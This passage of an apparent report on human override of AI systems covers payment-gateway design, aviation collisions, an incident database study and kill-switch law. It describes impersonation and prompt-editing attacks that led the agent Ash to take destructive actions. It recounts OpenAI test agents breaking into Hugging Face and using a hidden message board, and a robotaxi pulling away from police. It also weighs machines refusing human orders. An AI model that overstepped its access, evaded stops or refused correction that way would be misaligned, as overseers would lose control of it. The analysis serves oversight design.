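A warehouse robot might move towards a shelf at its top speed of 2 metres a second. Its simple, verified controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared, so the robot needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to that controller when the shelf is 2.2 metres away. If it switched at 1.5 metres, the controller would take over correctly, but the robot would still hit the shelf.

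For the purchasing agent, the simple controller could be a program that pays wages and taxes from a fixed list and holds all other payments. The monitor would have to switch to this program before a bad payment went out, since the program cannot retrieve the money. No person takes part in the switch. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* compares frameworks for controlling robots and lists monitoring and recovery for Simplex, but no human-override interface. Simplex can protect a system from errors by its more complex controller, but a tribunal's order would need a separate interface to take effect.

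### When a manager orders what a tribunal has barred

In the table, the gateway rejects the manager's order because no remaining option complies with it. It should show her which ruling blocks the payment and who can lift that ruling. She can then ask the company's lawyers to seek a release, or offer to deposit the money with a neutral party.

The tribunal's order is vulnerable because it reaches the gateway through the company's own staff. If the manager can delete the entry or relabel it as an ordinary note, the ranking does not protect the order from her. The company should lock the freeze in place so that only its lawyers can lift it, and only after the tribunal has agreed.

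Two rulings of the same rank are harder to reconcile. The supplier is not a party to the arbitration, so it could sue in court and win an order for payment while the tribunal's freeze still stands. The rulings would then contradict each other, and the table gives no way to choose between them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* proves that every action passes the checks, but it assumes that the rules contain no contradictions, so someone has to resolve this one outside the program. Until then, holding the money is usually the better default because the company can pay late more easily than it can recover a payment. The company may still be fined for the delay, so its lawyers should ask the court and the tribunal at once to reconcile their orders.

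A command can also be *stale*, meaning that circumstances have changed since someone gave it. If the manager approved the payment at 9:00, the tribunal froze it at 9:30 and the agent tries to send it at 10:00, the gateway must check the approval against the rulings in force at 10:00. A sensible rule is that permissions expire and prohibitions last until someone lifts them, because a lapsed permission only has to be requested again, while a lapsed prohibition may cost $49,000.

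An *ambiguous* command fits more than one action. If the officer writes "stop the payment" and the supplier has two unpaid invoices, the gateway should hold both payments and ask which one she means. If she writes "make the payment", it should pay neither until she specifies which one. In both cases, the gateway should show her the exact amount, payee and invoice number before she confirms.

### Commands from impostors

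The higher a system ranks its owner, the more an impostor gains by posing as the owner. Shapira and colleagues observed both the owner's priority and the impostor's advantage in a system called Ash. A researcher who was not Ash's owner pressed it to make amends for a privacy breach until it agreed to leave the chat server. Ash had been saying for over an hour that it would leave when its owner, Chris, wrote that the server was Ash's and that it should kick out whoever wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay, so the owner's command outranked the researcher's.

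Another researcher then exploited that ranking. They first changed their display name to "Chris" in a channel where Ash had already refused requests. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number had not changed, and refused again. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of the earlier refusals. This time Ash relied on the name and tone, and carried out the destructive orders that Perez recounts.

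Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. They add that this would help only on that one platform, and that an agent working across several services may have no stable ID to check. A gateway can do better by requiring a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The officer's signed command would state the action, the invoice, the time of issue, an expiry time and a serial number. The gateway would check four things:

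- The signature matches the officer's key.
- Her role allows her to give this kind of order.
- The command has not expired.
- Nobody has used the serial number before, so that an eavesdropper cannot send an old command again.

The signature has to cover the content of the command. Ash had also agreed to keep a link to a shared "constitution" that a researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, and Ash followed them, trying to shut down other agents on one holiday. A check on the link would have passed, because only the text behind it had changed.

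These are single cases from an exercise designed to find failures, and Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, which a newer version has since replaced. They show that the attacks can work, but are weak evidence of how often they would work now. Signatures also do not help if someone has stolen the officer's key or deceived her.

Requiring a signature for every stop command could be dangerous, though. Factory workers can press an emergency stop button without logging in. A company could let an unsigned stop command hold a payment for ten minutes while someone checks it, but ignore unsigned payment orders. It would also need to limit repeated stops from the same source, or a rival could keep freezing its payments.

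### The case for putting people first without exception

Any exception to human priority needs someone to decide when it applies. If the rule is "obey unless obeying would cause serious harm" and the agent judges whether it would, the agent makes the final decision on every order. This is a poor arrangement when people want to stop the agent because they distrust its judgement.

An absolute rule is also easier to test. An engineer can send a gateway a thousand stop commands and count how many it carries out. To test a rule with an exception for serious harm, she would first have to decide whether the harm in each case was serious. Attackers could also exploit the exception by planting a false warning in an invoice that stopping the agent would cut off a hospital's oxygen.

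However, if human commands always outrank the system's decisions, the system must carry out every mistaken order. The person giving the order may be late, misinformed or acting against a court's ruling, and the system may have better information. The rule also doesn't settle conflicts between two people's orders unless it ranks the people. Aviation offers the clearest evidence on both sides because investigators can reconstruct, second by second, who ordered what.

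### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The units on converging aircraft coordinate, so one crew gets an order to climb and the other gets an order to descend.

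The air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. According to Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the crew to climb just as he finished speaking. The copilot pointed this out, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Seven seconds after the TCAS instruction, the controller repeated his order. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew obeyed their own TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions. All 71 people on board died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

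The controller had less information than the machines. Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) describes him monitoring two radar screens and two radio frequencies while a colleague took a break. Maintenance had put his collision alarm out of service. The Boeing's crew didn't report their TCAS descent until 23 seconds after it began, because the frequency was busy. The controller also told the Tupolev crew to look for the other aircraft on their right when it was on their left.

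The crews were also working under different rules. According to FlightGlobal, Russian procedure ranked the controller above TCAS, while European procedure did the reverse. The BFU also found the Tupolev operator's manual contradictory. The manual described the controller's measures as the main condition of collision avoidance and the TCAS order as a recommendation, yet it prohibited any manoeuvre against that order.

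This collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had used the same ranking, whether it put the controller or TCAS first. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended towards 35,000. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. Systems that share a road, an airspace or a bank account therefore need a common ranking, even if each operator's own ranking is defensible.

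#### Why the rule favours the machine

An earlier near miss shows why controllers are a poor final authority in such moments. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan meant to order a DC-10 to descend but gave the order to a Boeing 747 instead. The 747's crew read the order back with their own flight number, and neither the trainee nor his supervisor noticed the mistake. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, so both aircraft were descending when they narrowly missed each other.

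The pilot feared that the aircraft would stall if he pulled up, because his engines were at idle. Investigators calculated that he had some margin, since he was flying at about 280 knots and the stall speed was 215. But he had no time to work this out, which is a good reason to decide beforehand whether the human's command or the system's decision takes priority.

The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures in November 2003 in response to both events, Flight Safety Foundation reports. Crews must now follow a TCAS order immediately, even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Only warnings of a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) or the ground ahead take precedence. A stalling aircraft could lose control if it tried to climb, so the rule, like ISO 13850, ranks a few protective functions above its main command.

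The change does not show that machines should generally overrule people. In these aircraft TCAS only issued instructions, and a pilot carried them out. A later US safety plan on SKYbrary proposes stronger guidance on following TCAS but allows for language on the pilot's final authority. The rule ranks a machine in the cockpit above a human on the ground, in a conflict that lasts less than a minute. A finance officer who has spent an hour on the phone to the warehouse is in a much better position than the Zurich controller was.

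### When software overrules the pilot

Flight-envelope protection goes further than TCAS because it acts on the controls. On the Airbus A320, the flight computers normally keep the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose so far that the wings stall, however far she moves the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls resist such a manoeuvre, but a pilot who uses enough force can still make it. A gateway could copy either design, by refusing a large payment or by requiring a second confirmation.

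A hard limit helps a pilot who has to avoid a mountain, because she can pull back fully and let the computer find the steepest safe climb. But the limit depends on accurate measurements. In October 2008, one of three data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, injuring more than 100 people in the cabin.

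The Boeing 737 MAX showed that people can have formal authority over software and still be unable to override it in practice. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when it calculated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed on the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that led to the plane's grounding in 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

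The pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still gave a high reading. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic tail movements on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before the crash. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

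Two cut-out switches did provide a latching override. A different Lion Air crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. But the switches also cut off the electric motor that pilots used to correct the tail's position. The Ethiopian crew used them and then could not turn the backup wheel by hand at the speed they were flying. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, electric power to the tail was later back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Such an override should stay in force and disable only the function that has gone wrong.

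The FAA required changes to the software before the aircraft could carry passengers again. MCAS now compares two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### Orders that a machine may refuse

A guide dog that sees a car coming will not cross the road, even if its handler tells it to. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, proposes that artificial systems should be able to refuse in the same way, through five steps. The purchasing agent could apply them to the manager's order as follows:

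1. Keep a standing objective in view, such as complying with rulings that bind the company.
2. Identify the manager's immediate goal, which is to earn the discount.
3. Infer how she plans to reach it, by paying in full today.
4. Check whether the plan fits both objectives, and find that the tribunal has barred it.
5. Mediate, by proposing another plan, asking a question or refusing.

At the last step, the agent could ask the supplier to extend the discount until the tribunal decides. That might get the manager what she wants without breaching the freeze, which would be more useful than just a rejection from the gateway.

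When the guide dog refuses, the pair stay on the pavement. Mirsky also considers bolder forms of disobedience, such as a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. These forms differ in how much harm a mistake does and in who can correct it. If the agent wrongly refuses to pay, the manager can ask the bank to make the payment, but if it wrongly refuses to stop, or leaves the area its operator confined it to, she may have no other way to control it. The guide-dog case therefore supports a right to refuse to start something, but gives little support to a right to refuse to stop.

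Mirsky acknowledges that someone could exploit a system's capacity to disobey to switch off its safeguards, and calls for a second layer of protection around that capacity. In an example of this risk, Ash emailed its contacts false accusations against a named person after a researcher posing as its owner told it of an invented emergency and asked it to spread the word. Mirsky would also start with fully cooperative settings, define the limits of refusal clearly and leave ultimate control with human designers. The paper argues for a research programme and does not test whether a system can refuse only the right orders, so designers have little evidence to rely on.

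### How well people use an override

A right to override helps only if people use it well, which they don't always do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green draws on studies in which people followed bad recommendations and rejected good ones. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people who monitored a simulated flight with a fairly reliable automatic aid did worse than people without one, partly because they missed events that the aid failed to flag.

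Overrides can also be biased. Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received risk scores and a recommendation to release most defendants without money bail. Among moderate-risk defendants, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The people in these studies had time to consider the advice, and people may make more errors when they have only seconds.

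Such findings weaken the case for relying on a human check, but they do not show that the machine's decision should be final. A person who misses some of an automatic aid's errors would do no better without the power to correct the ones she notices. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. The Zurich controller had the power and the intentions but lacked the relevant facts.

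In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid says that, in practice, a person needs enough time, enough knowledge and practised skill to control a system. He adds that the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system, or the person may just click "OK". The finance officer meets this condition because she heard about the missing goods from the warehouse, but a bookkeeper who saw only the agent's summary would not. Where people cannot meet the conditions, McDermid suggests an automatic off switch, like the one that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. People then exercise control earlier, when they decide whether the system is safe enough to use.

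### What would justify each ranking

Whether a person's order should override the system's decision depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on how reliable she is. Suppose that a wrongful payment costs the company $49,000, which it cannot recover, and that a needless delay costs $866, the discount minus the interest earned by waiting. If the officer orders a hold, and *p* is the probability that she is right, the gateway should obey her whenever $49,000 × *p* exceeds $866 × (1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above about 1.7 per cent.

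If she instead orders the gateway to release a payment that it has held, the costs of the two possible mistakes are swapped, and her order should prevail only if she is right more than 98.3 per cent of the time. An officer who is right nine times in ten should therefore be obeyed when she orders a hold but not when she orders a payment, even though she is equally reliable in both cases. This justifies giving human orders to stop near-absolute priority wherever stopping is safe and loses little, and placing protective limits above human orders to act wherever a mistake is irreversible.

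In flight, climbing, descending and doing nothing can each be fatal, so no option is a safe default. The ranking should then depend on whether the person or the system is more often right when they disagree. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, the person is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 14 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90). The system is right in about 68 per cent of those disagreements, which would justify ranking it first if nobody had time to find out more.

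Average accuracy conceals the cases that matter most. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time may be wrong every time its sensor fails, as MCAS was. A system that ranks above the person at the controls therefore needs an independent check on its inputs, and must lose its priority when they fail that check. The person also needs a latching override that affects only that function, in case the check itself fails.

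## What stopped harmful AI systems, and what was missing when nothing did

Even a stop command that outranks everything else in a system does no good if nobody gives it. Perez examined 1,400 incidents in which an AI system had caused harm or nearly done so. In four out of five of the incidents he kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit organisation. Perez used a May 2026 copy, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, and set 80 aside to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 under written rules without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, they read the database's summary and up to eight reports. Where the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled the rest by rules he had registered beforehand.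 He had registered those rules after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents.

Perez dropped 187 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80 per cent. An apology, a later software fix or a lawsuit did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already done.

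The rules don't seem to explain this distinction. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Perez counts that as a stop, although the harm was as complete as in the mall case. Treating the mall case the same way would lower the share of incidents without a stop. But he counted most doubtful cases as stops, and counting them the other way would raise the share to about 86 per cent.

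### What stopped the other 241

Private decisions account for 76 of the 241 stops. Microsoft, for instance, took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts. Agencies and governments ordered another 58, including California's 2021 suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. Courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Technical cut-offs that worked in real time stopped only 32 systems, or 13 per cent of the total.

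Some of the court cases are weak examples of a court stopping a system. Perez includes an Australian ruling that cancelled a welfare debt calculated by an automated system, but the government had already stopped raising debts that way. The ruling on facial recognition in the São Paulo metro is a clearer example because the court ordered a halt to a system in use. The courts relied on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights law, in 28 of the 41 cases, and on private claims, such as contract, in the other 13.

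Perez concludes that institutions usually stop harmful AI and that switches seldom do. This is true of the incidents in the database, but a technical cut-off that works often prevents the harm, so there is no incident to report. Newspapers cover product withdrawals, for example, but not a payment gateway refusing a payment. Perez accepts that quiet successes are less likely to enter the database. This must affect technical cut-offs more than court orders, so the 13 per cent figure is poor evidence of how often built-in controls work.

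### What could have stopped the rest

For each incident, the models also classified whether a stop would have been feasible. A stop was *available* if someone could have activated it by pressing a switch or using a legal power. It was *possible but absent* if someone would first have had to build a technology or create a legal authority. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez recorded that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126.

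His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Courts could have stopped using it at any time. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it in sentencing, with cautions, and no other body halted it. His example of missing technology is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car's Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The car had working brakes but no way to recognise the trailer in time to use them.

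The models did not classify any incident as impossible in principle to stop, but a stop counted as possible even if the technology for it did not yet exist.

"Missing authority" is also ambiguous. Suppose a company could switch off its own harmful system, but no law requires it to and no outsider can force it to. One coder might call the stop available because the company could use it, while another might call it absent because nobody could make the company use it. Claude and Codex disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. The second description is more useful to an outsider who wants to enforce a ruling, because a company's right to stop its own system does not help her if the company refuses.

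### The result reverses for agents

Perez's figure for missing legal authority is 80 per cent overall (506 of 632), but it varies widely between kinds of system. He counts a system as agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, which includes driverless cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. Assistive systems help a person decide, and non-agentic systems fit neither description. The table gives his counts, except for the numbers of unused stops, which were calculated from the others by subtraction.

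| | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 | 1,213 |
| Something stopped the system | 155 (17.6%) | 48 (22.9%) | 38 (31.7%) | 241 (19.9%) |
| A stop was available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 | 340 |
| Legal authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 | 506 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 | 126 |

When nothing stopped the system, legal authority was what was missing in 87 per cent of non-agentic cases but only 14 per cent of agentic ones. The share varied about as much by kind of harm. Legal authority was missing in 92 per cent of cases of economic harm, 90 per cent of societal harm and 83 per cent of informational harm, but only 20 per cent of physical harm. Of the 64 physical harm cases, 13 lacked legal authority and 51 lacked the technology.

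Press summaries make this easy to miss. The Indian newspaper Financial Express, writing about the paper's September version, reported that the missing element was legal in four out of five cases, but didn't break this down by type of system. It also wrote that roughly 80 per cent of the incidents had "no usable stop". By the October figures, about a third of those incidents had a usable stop that nobody used.

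The overall figure of 80 per cent depends on the mix of incidents, and non-agentic systems account for 538 of the 632 cases in which a stop was absent. Legal authority was missing in 87 per cent of the non-agentic cases and 14 per cent of the agent cases. If each group made up half of the cases and these shares stayed the same, legal authority would be missing in only about half. As companies deploy more agents, the 80 per cent figure will become a worse guide to new incidents.

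The evidence on agents is thin, though, and mostly concerns vehicles and machines. Of the 30 agentic cases of missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Excluding cases of physical harm leaves three agentic cases of missing authority and eight of missing technology. Eleven cases are too few to establish what a company with a purchasing agent is most likely to lack. Perez also did not plan this breakdown in advance and presents it as exploratory.

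The "missing technology" is often a way to notice the danger. Of the 51 cases of physical harm, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice. Companies can switch off a chatbot in seconds, so in these cases they presumably lacked a reliable way to recognise a dangerous conversation as it happened.

The row of unused stops deserves more attention than Perez gives it. Of the 82 agentic incidents in which nothing stopped the system, 47 had an available stop that went unused. For agents, leaving an existing stop unused was more common than lacking the technology or authority to stop the system. This result depends on the disputed line between available and absent stops, so the exact number is uncertain.

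#### Why more autonomous systems were stopped more often

The share of incidents with a stop rises from 17.6 per cent for non-agentic systems to 22.9 per cent for assistive and 31.7 per cent for agentic ones. Even with the type of harm held constant, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or whether those machines pose greater risks. Some of them may also be easier to stop under existing law. A driverless car, for example, needs a permit that an agency can suspend, while a program that makes fake pictures usually does not.

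Hardly any of these systems resisted being stopped. Perez found two such incidents among the 1,213. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Laboratory shutdown tests produce resistance more often, but researchers design many of them to provoke it.

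### How reliable the study is

The database contains only reported incidents, which are not a representative sample of all incidents. Half date from 2024 or later, and visible harms such as deepfakes are more likely to be recorded than less visible failures inside a company. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. Outsiders seldom learn of such incidents unless a company or an investigator discloses them. If many are missing from the database, agents are a larger part of the problem than their 10 per cent share of Perez's incidents suggests.

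Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Some of that agreement is luck, because two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often match by accident. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of incidents on which the coders agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. With 80 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.46 means that the coders would have agreed on about 63 per cent of incidents by chance. The rules worked less well on the full set than in their last trial, on a fresh sample, where kappa for what stopped the system was 0.77. Perez points out that kappa tends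 to understate agreement when one answer dominates.

The finding that most harmful systems ran on without a stop holds up fairly well despite these doubts. Of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 82.6 per cent had no stop. But two models can make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed and corrected five. He deliberately chose hard and high-stakes cases, so the error rate across all the incidents is probably lower than five in 24, though nobody knows by how much.

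#### The rule about harmful content

The split between law and technology is less secure. Perez could not measure how well the models agreed on it, because he recorded it only after settling the answer on feasibility. The split also depends heavily on a coding rule that treats harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a case of missing legal authority. Perez chose this rule because such cases mainly lack a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders.

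Both models read that rule before they started, so their agreement does not test it. Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority, Codex cited it in 322, and both cited it in 249. As a check, Perez reversed 78 cases that the rule had settled after the models disagreed. The legal share fell from 80 to 77 per cent when he counted them as unused stops, and to 68 per cent when he counted them as missing technology.

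A stricter check would count as missing technology all 249 cases in which both models cited the rule. Missing authority would then account for 257 of 632 cases, or 41 per cent, and missing technology would become the more common gap. Excluding the 249 cases instead would put missing authority at 257 of 383, or 67 per cent. The 41 per cent figure may be too low, because a model may have cited the rule in a case that it would have classified the same way without it. Still, the choice of rule can change which gap appears more common.

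For deepfakes, what was missing depends on when the stop is supposed to happen. Stopping them before they appear requires better technology, because nobody can reliably filter out all harmful content in advance, as stated in the coding instructions. Once a victim has reported a picture, the platform can take it down, and she needs a right to make it do so. The US Congress created such a right for intimate images in 2025, with a 48-hour deadline. Timing also explains much of the difference between COMPAS, which courts had years to drop, and the Tesla, which had seconds to brake.

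### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after Perez's copy of the database was made. OpenAI had the right to stop its own agents and could have done so within minutes of deciding to, so neither missing law nor missing technology explains the attack well. OpenAI had also received a warning two weeks earlier.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and found that the agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". On 5 July, after the agents' activity made the server fail, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By 11 July, agents from the new runs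 were executing commands on Hugging Face's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the June run would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started later. Stopping it would have helped if OpenAI had then kept the tests off until it understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI writes that the incident response leaders did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

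In Perez's terms, the stop on 27 June was available but unused. He asks whether law or technology was missing only where a stop was absent, so his question does not cover a company that can stop its system but misjudges the danger. A regulator with the power to halt the agents would not have helped much during the attack, since it would not have known whom to order to stop them. Better monitoring might have helped. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products. It says those safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

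#### The victim acted first

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that monitoring software that uses language models had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company closed the entry point, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also told law enforcement, but did not know which model the agents ran on or who was operating them.

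Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

It is less clear how much these defences did to end the attack. OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that Hugging Face had "detected and stopped the activity" on its infrastructure. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and could not establish why. The agents' messages dropped off towards the end of the next day. Part of the attack may therefore have stopped because the runs ended, rather than because of the defences.

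The three investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices with over a thousand records of the agents' work. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period started on 26 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The account of the decision on 27 June, and of how OpenAI later traced the attack, therefore relies on what the company said.

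#### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July about agents gaining powers inside OpenAI's own network led it to discover that it was the attacker Hugging Face had been looking for. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they told Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already revoked them.

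Tracing the attack had taken nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's systems and four from the public disclosure. During that time, neither company could bring about a full stop alone, because Hugging Face could see the damage and controlled the machines under attack but had no power over the agents, while OpenAI, which controlled the agents, did not know they were doing any damage. Hugging Face acted first because it had noticed the harm. The alert on 19 July showed that OpenAI's agents were still gaining unauthorized access six days after the attack on Hugging Face had died down.

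Once OpenAI knew, it stopped the active tests on 20 July and blocked anyone from running them again. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the family of internal models that had driven most of the attack. It halted all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI took nine days to find everything it had to switch off, even though it had full authority over the models and most of the company was working on the problem.

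## What present law requires operators to be able to stop

No American law on AI required OpenAI to keep a working way to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Investment firms that trade by computer in the European Union have had a similar duty since January 2018, and companies that run driverless cars in California have had one since July 2026. Both sets of rules are much more specific than the general laws on AI. They specify who can call for a stop and through what channel, and they set time limits.

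### Trading programs

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers firms whose programs choose or place trading orders automatically. Article 12 requires each firm to have a "kill functionality" that can, in an emergency, immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, which lets it cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling everyone else's.

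Other articles require that someone can use the function in time. Compliance staff must at all hours either have access to it or be able to reach someone who does. The trader in charge and a risk team that does not answer to that trader must both monitor trading as it happens, and their alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The financial regulator and the trading venues must be able to reach these people at any time, and the firm must test the contact lines periodically. The firm must also test once a year whether its controls still work at twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

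A program that sends 200 orders a second will have sent 1,000 in the five seconds before the alert appears, and will send more while someone reads it. The regulation therefore also requires automatic checks on each order's price and size before it leaves the firm. If a trading strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This works like the latch on an emergency stop button, and it is one of the few legal rules on who may restart an automated system.

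The kill function cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted, so the firm keeps any shares the program has already bought. The firm therefore also needs a plan for managing its open positions, and must be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market.

The regulator can telephone the firm's staff, but this regulation does not let it operate the kill function itself. The European Commission's companion *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) puts a second kill function at the trading venue. The venue uses it when a member cannot delete its own orders and asks for help, when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders, or after the regulator or the market operator orders a suspension. A suspension can therefore take effect at the venue even if the firm does nothing.

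The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must automatically reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. The broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, so that a client's program cannot bypass them. The rule does not mention a kill switch or set a deadline for stopping a faulty program.

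On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had no adequate procedure for such an emergency, and its staff worsened the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under the rule the following year. A broadly worded duty can therefore support a penalty after a failure, but this one did not ensure that Knight's staff had a rehearsed way to stop the program.

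### Driverless cars in California

California (2024) enacted a law that lets an emergency dispatcher, police officer or first responder send a manufacturer of driverless cars an *emergency geofencing message*, which identifies an area and directs the cars to leave or avoid it. They can send one when a sudden event, such as a fire, demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. The manufacturer must pass the direction on to its fleet within two minutes of receiving the message. The message includes the restriction's duration, which the official can extend.

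The same statute also covers stopping a single car. Manufacturers must staff an emergency telephone line whenever their cars are on public roads, and a remote operator must answer within 30 seconds. Most of the cars also need a two-way voice device that lets an officer beside the car reach the operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the officer directs, or let the officer move it. These duties have applied since 1 July 2026, according to the California DMV's *DMV Highlights New Laws in 2025*. They would have helped the San Francisco officer who stopped a Cruise robotaxi in 2022 and then saw it pull away.

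The deadlines are tight, but the statute leaves some gaps. The manufacturer has two minutes to send the direction, and a car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 0.8 miles in that time, so it could reach the fire before the direction reaches it. The statute also does not specify how the manufacturer should verify that a geofencing message came from a real official, although the two sides can settle this when they set up the channel. The manufacturer has up to 30 business days to provide the information needed for that setup, so a fire department that first asks during an emergency may not get it in time.

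The state's motor vehicle department must refuse to renew or expand a manufacturer's permit unless the manufacturer certifies that it complies with the rules on the telephone line, the voice device and access to any manual override in the car. The certificate does not cover the two-minute geofencing rule. Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the certificate, the voice device and the override rule, but must still have the telephone line and respond to geofencing messages.

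### The EU AI Act

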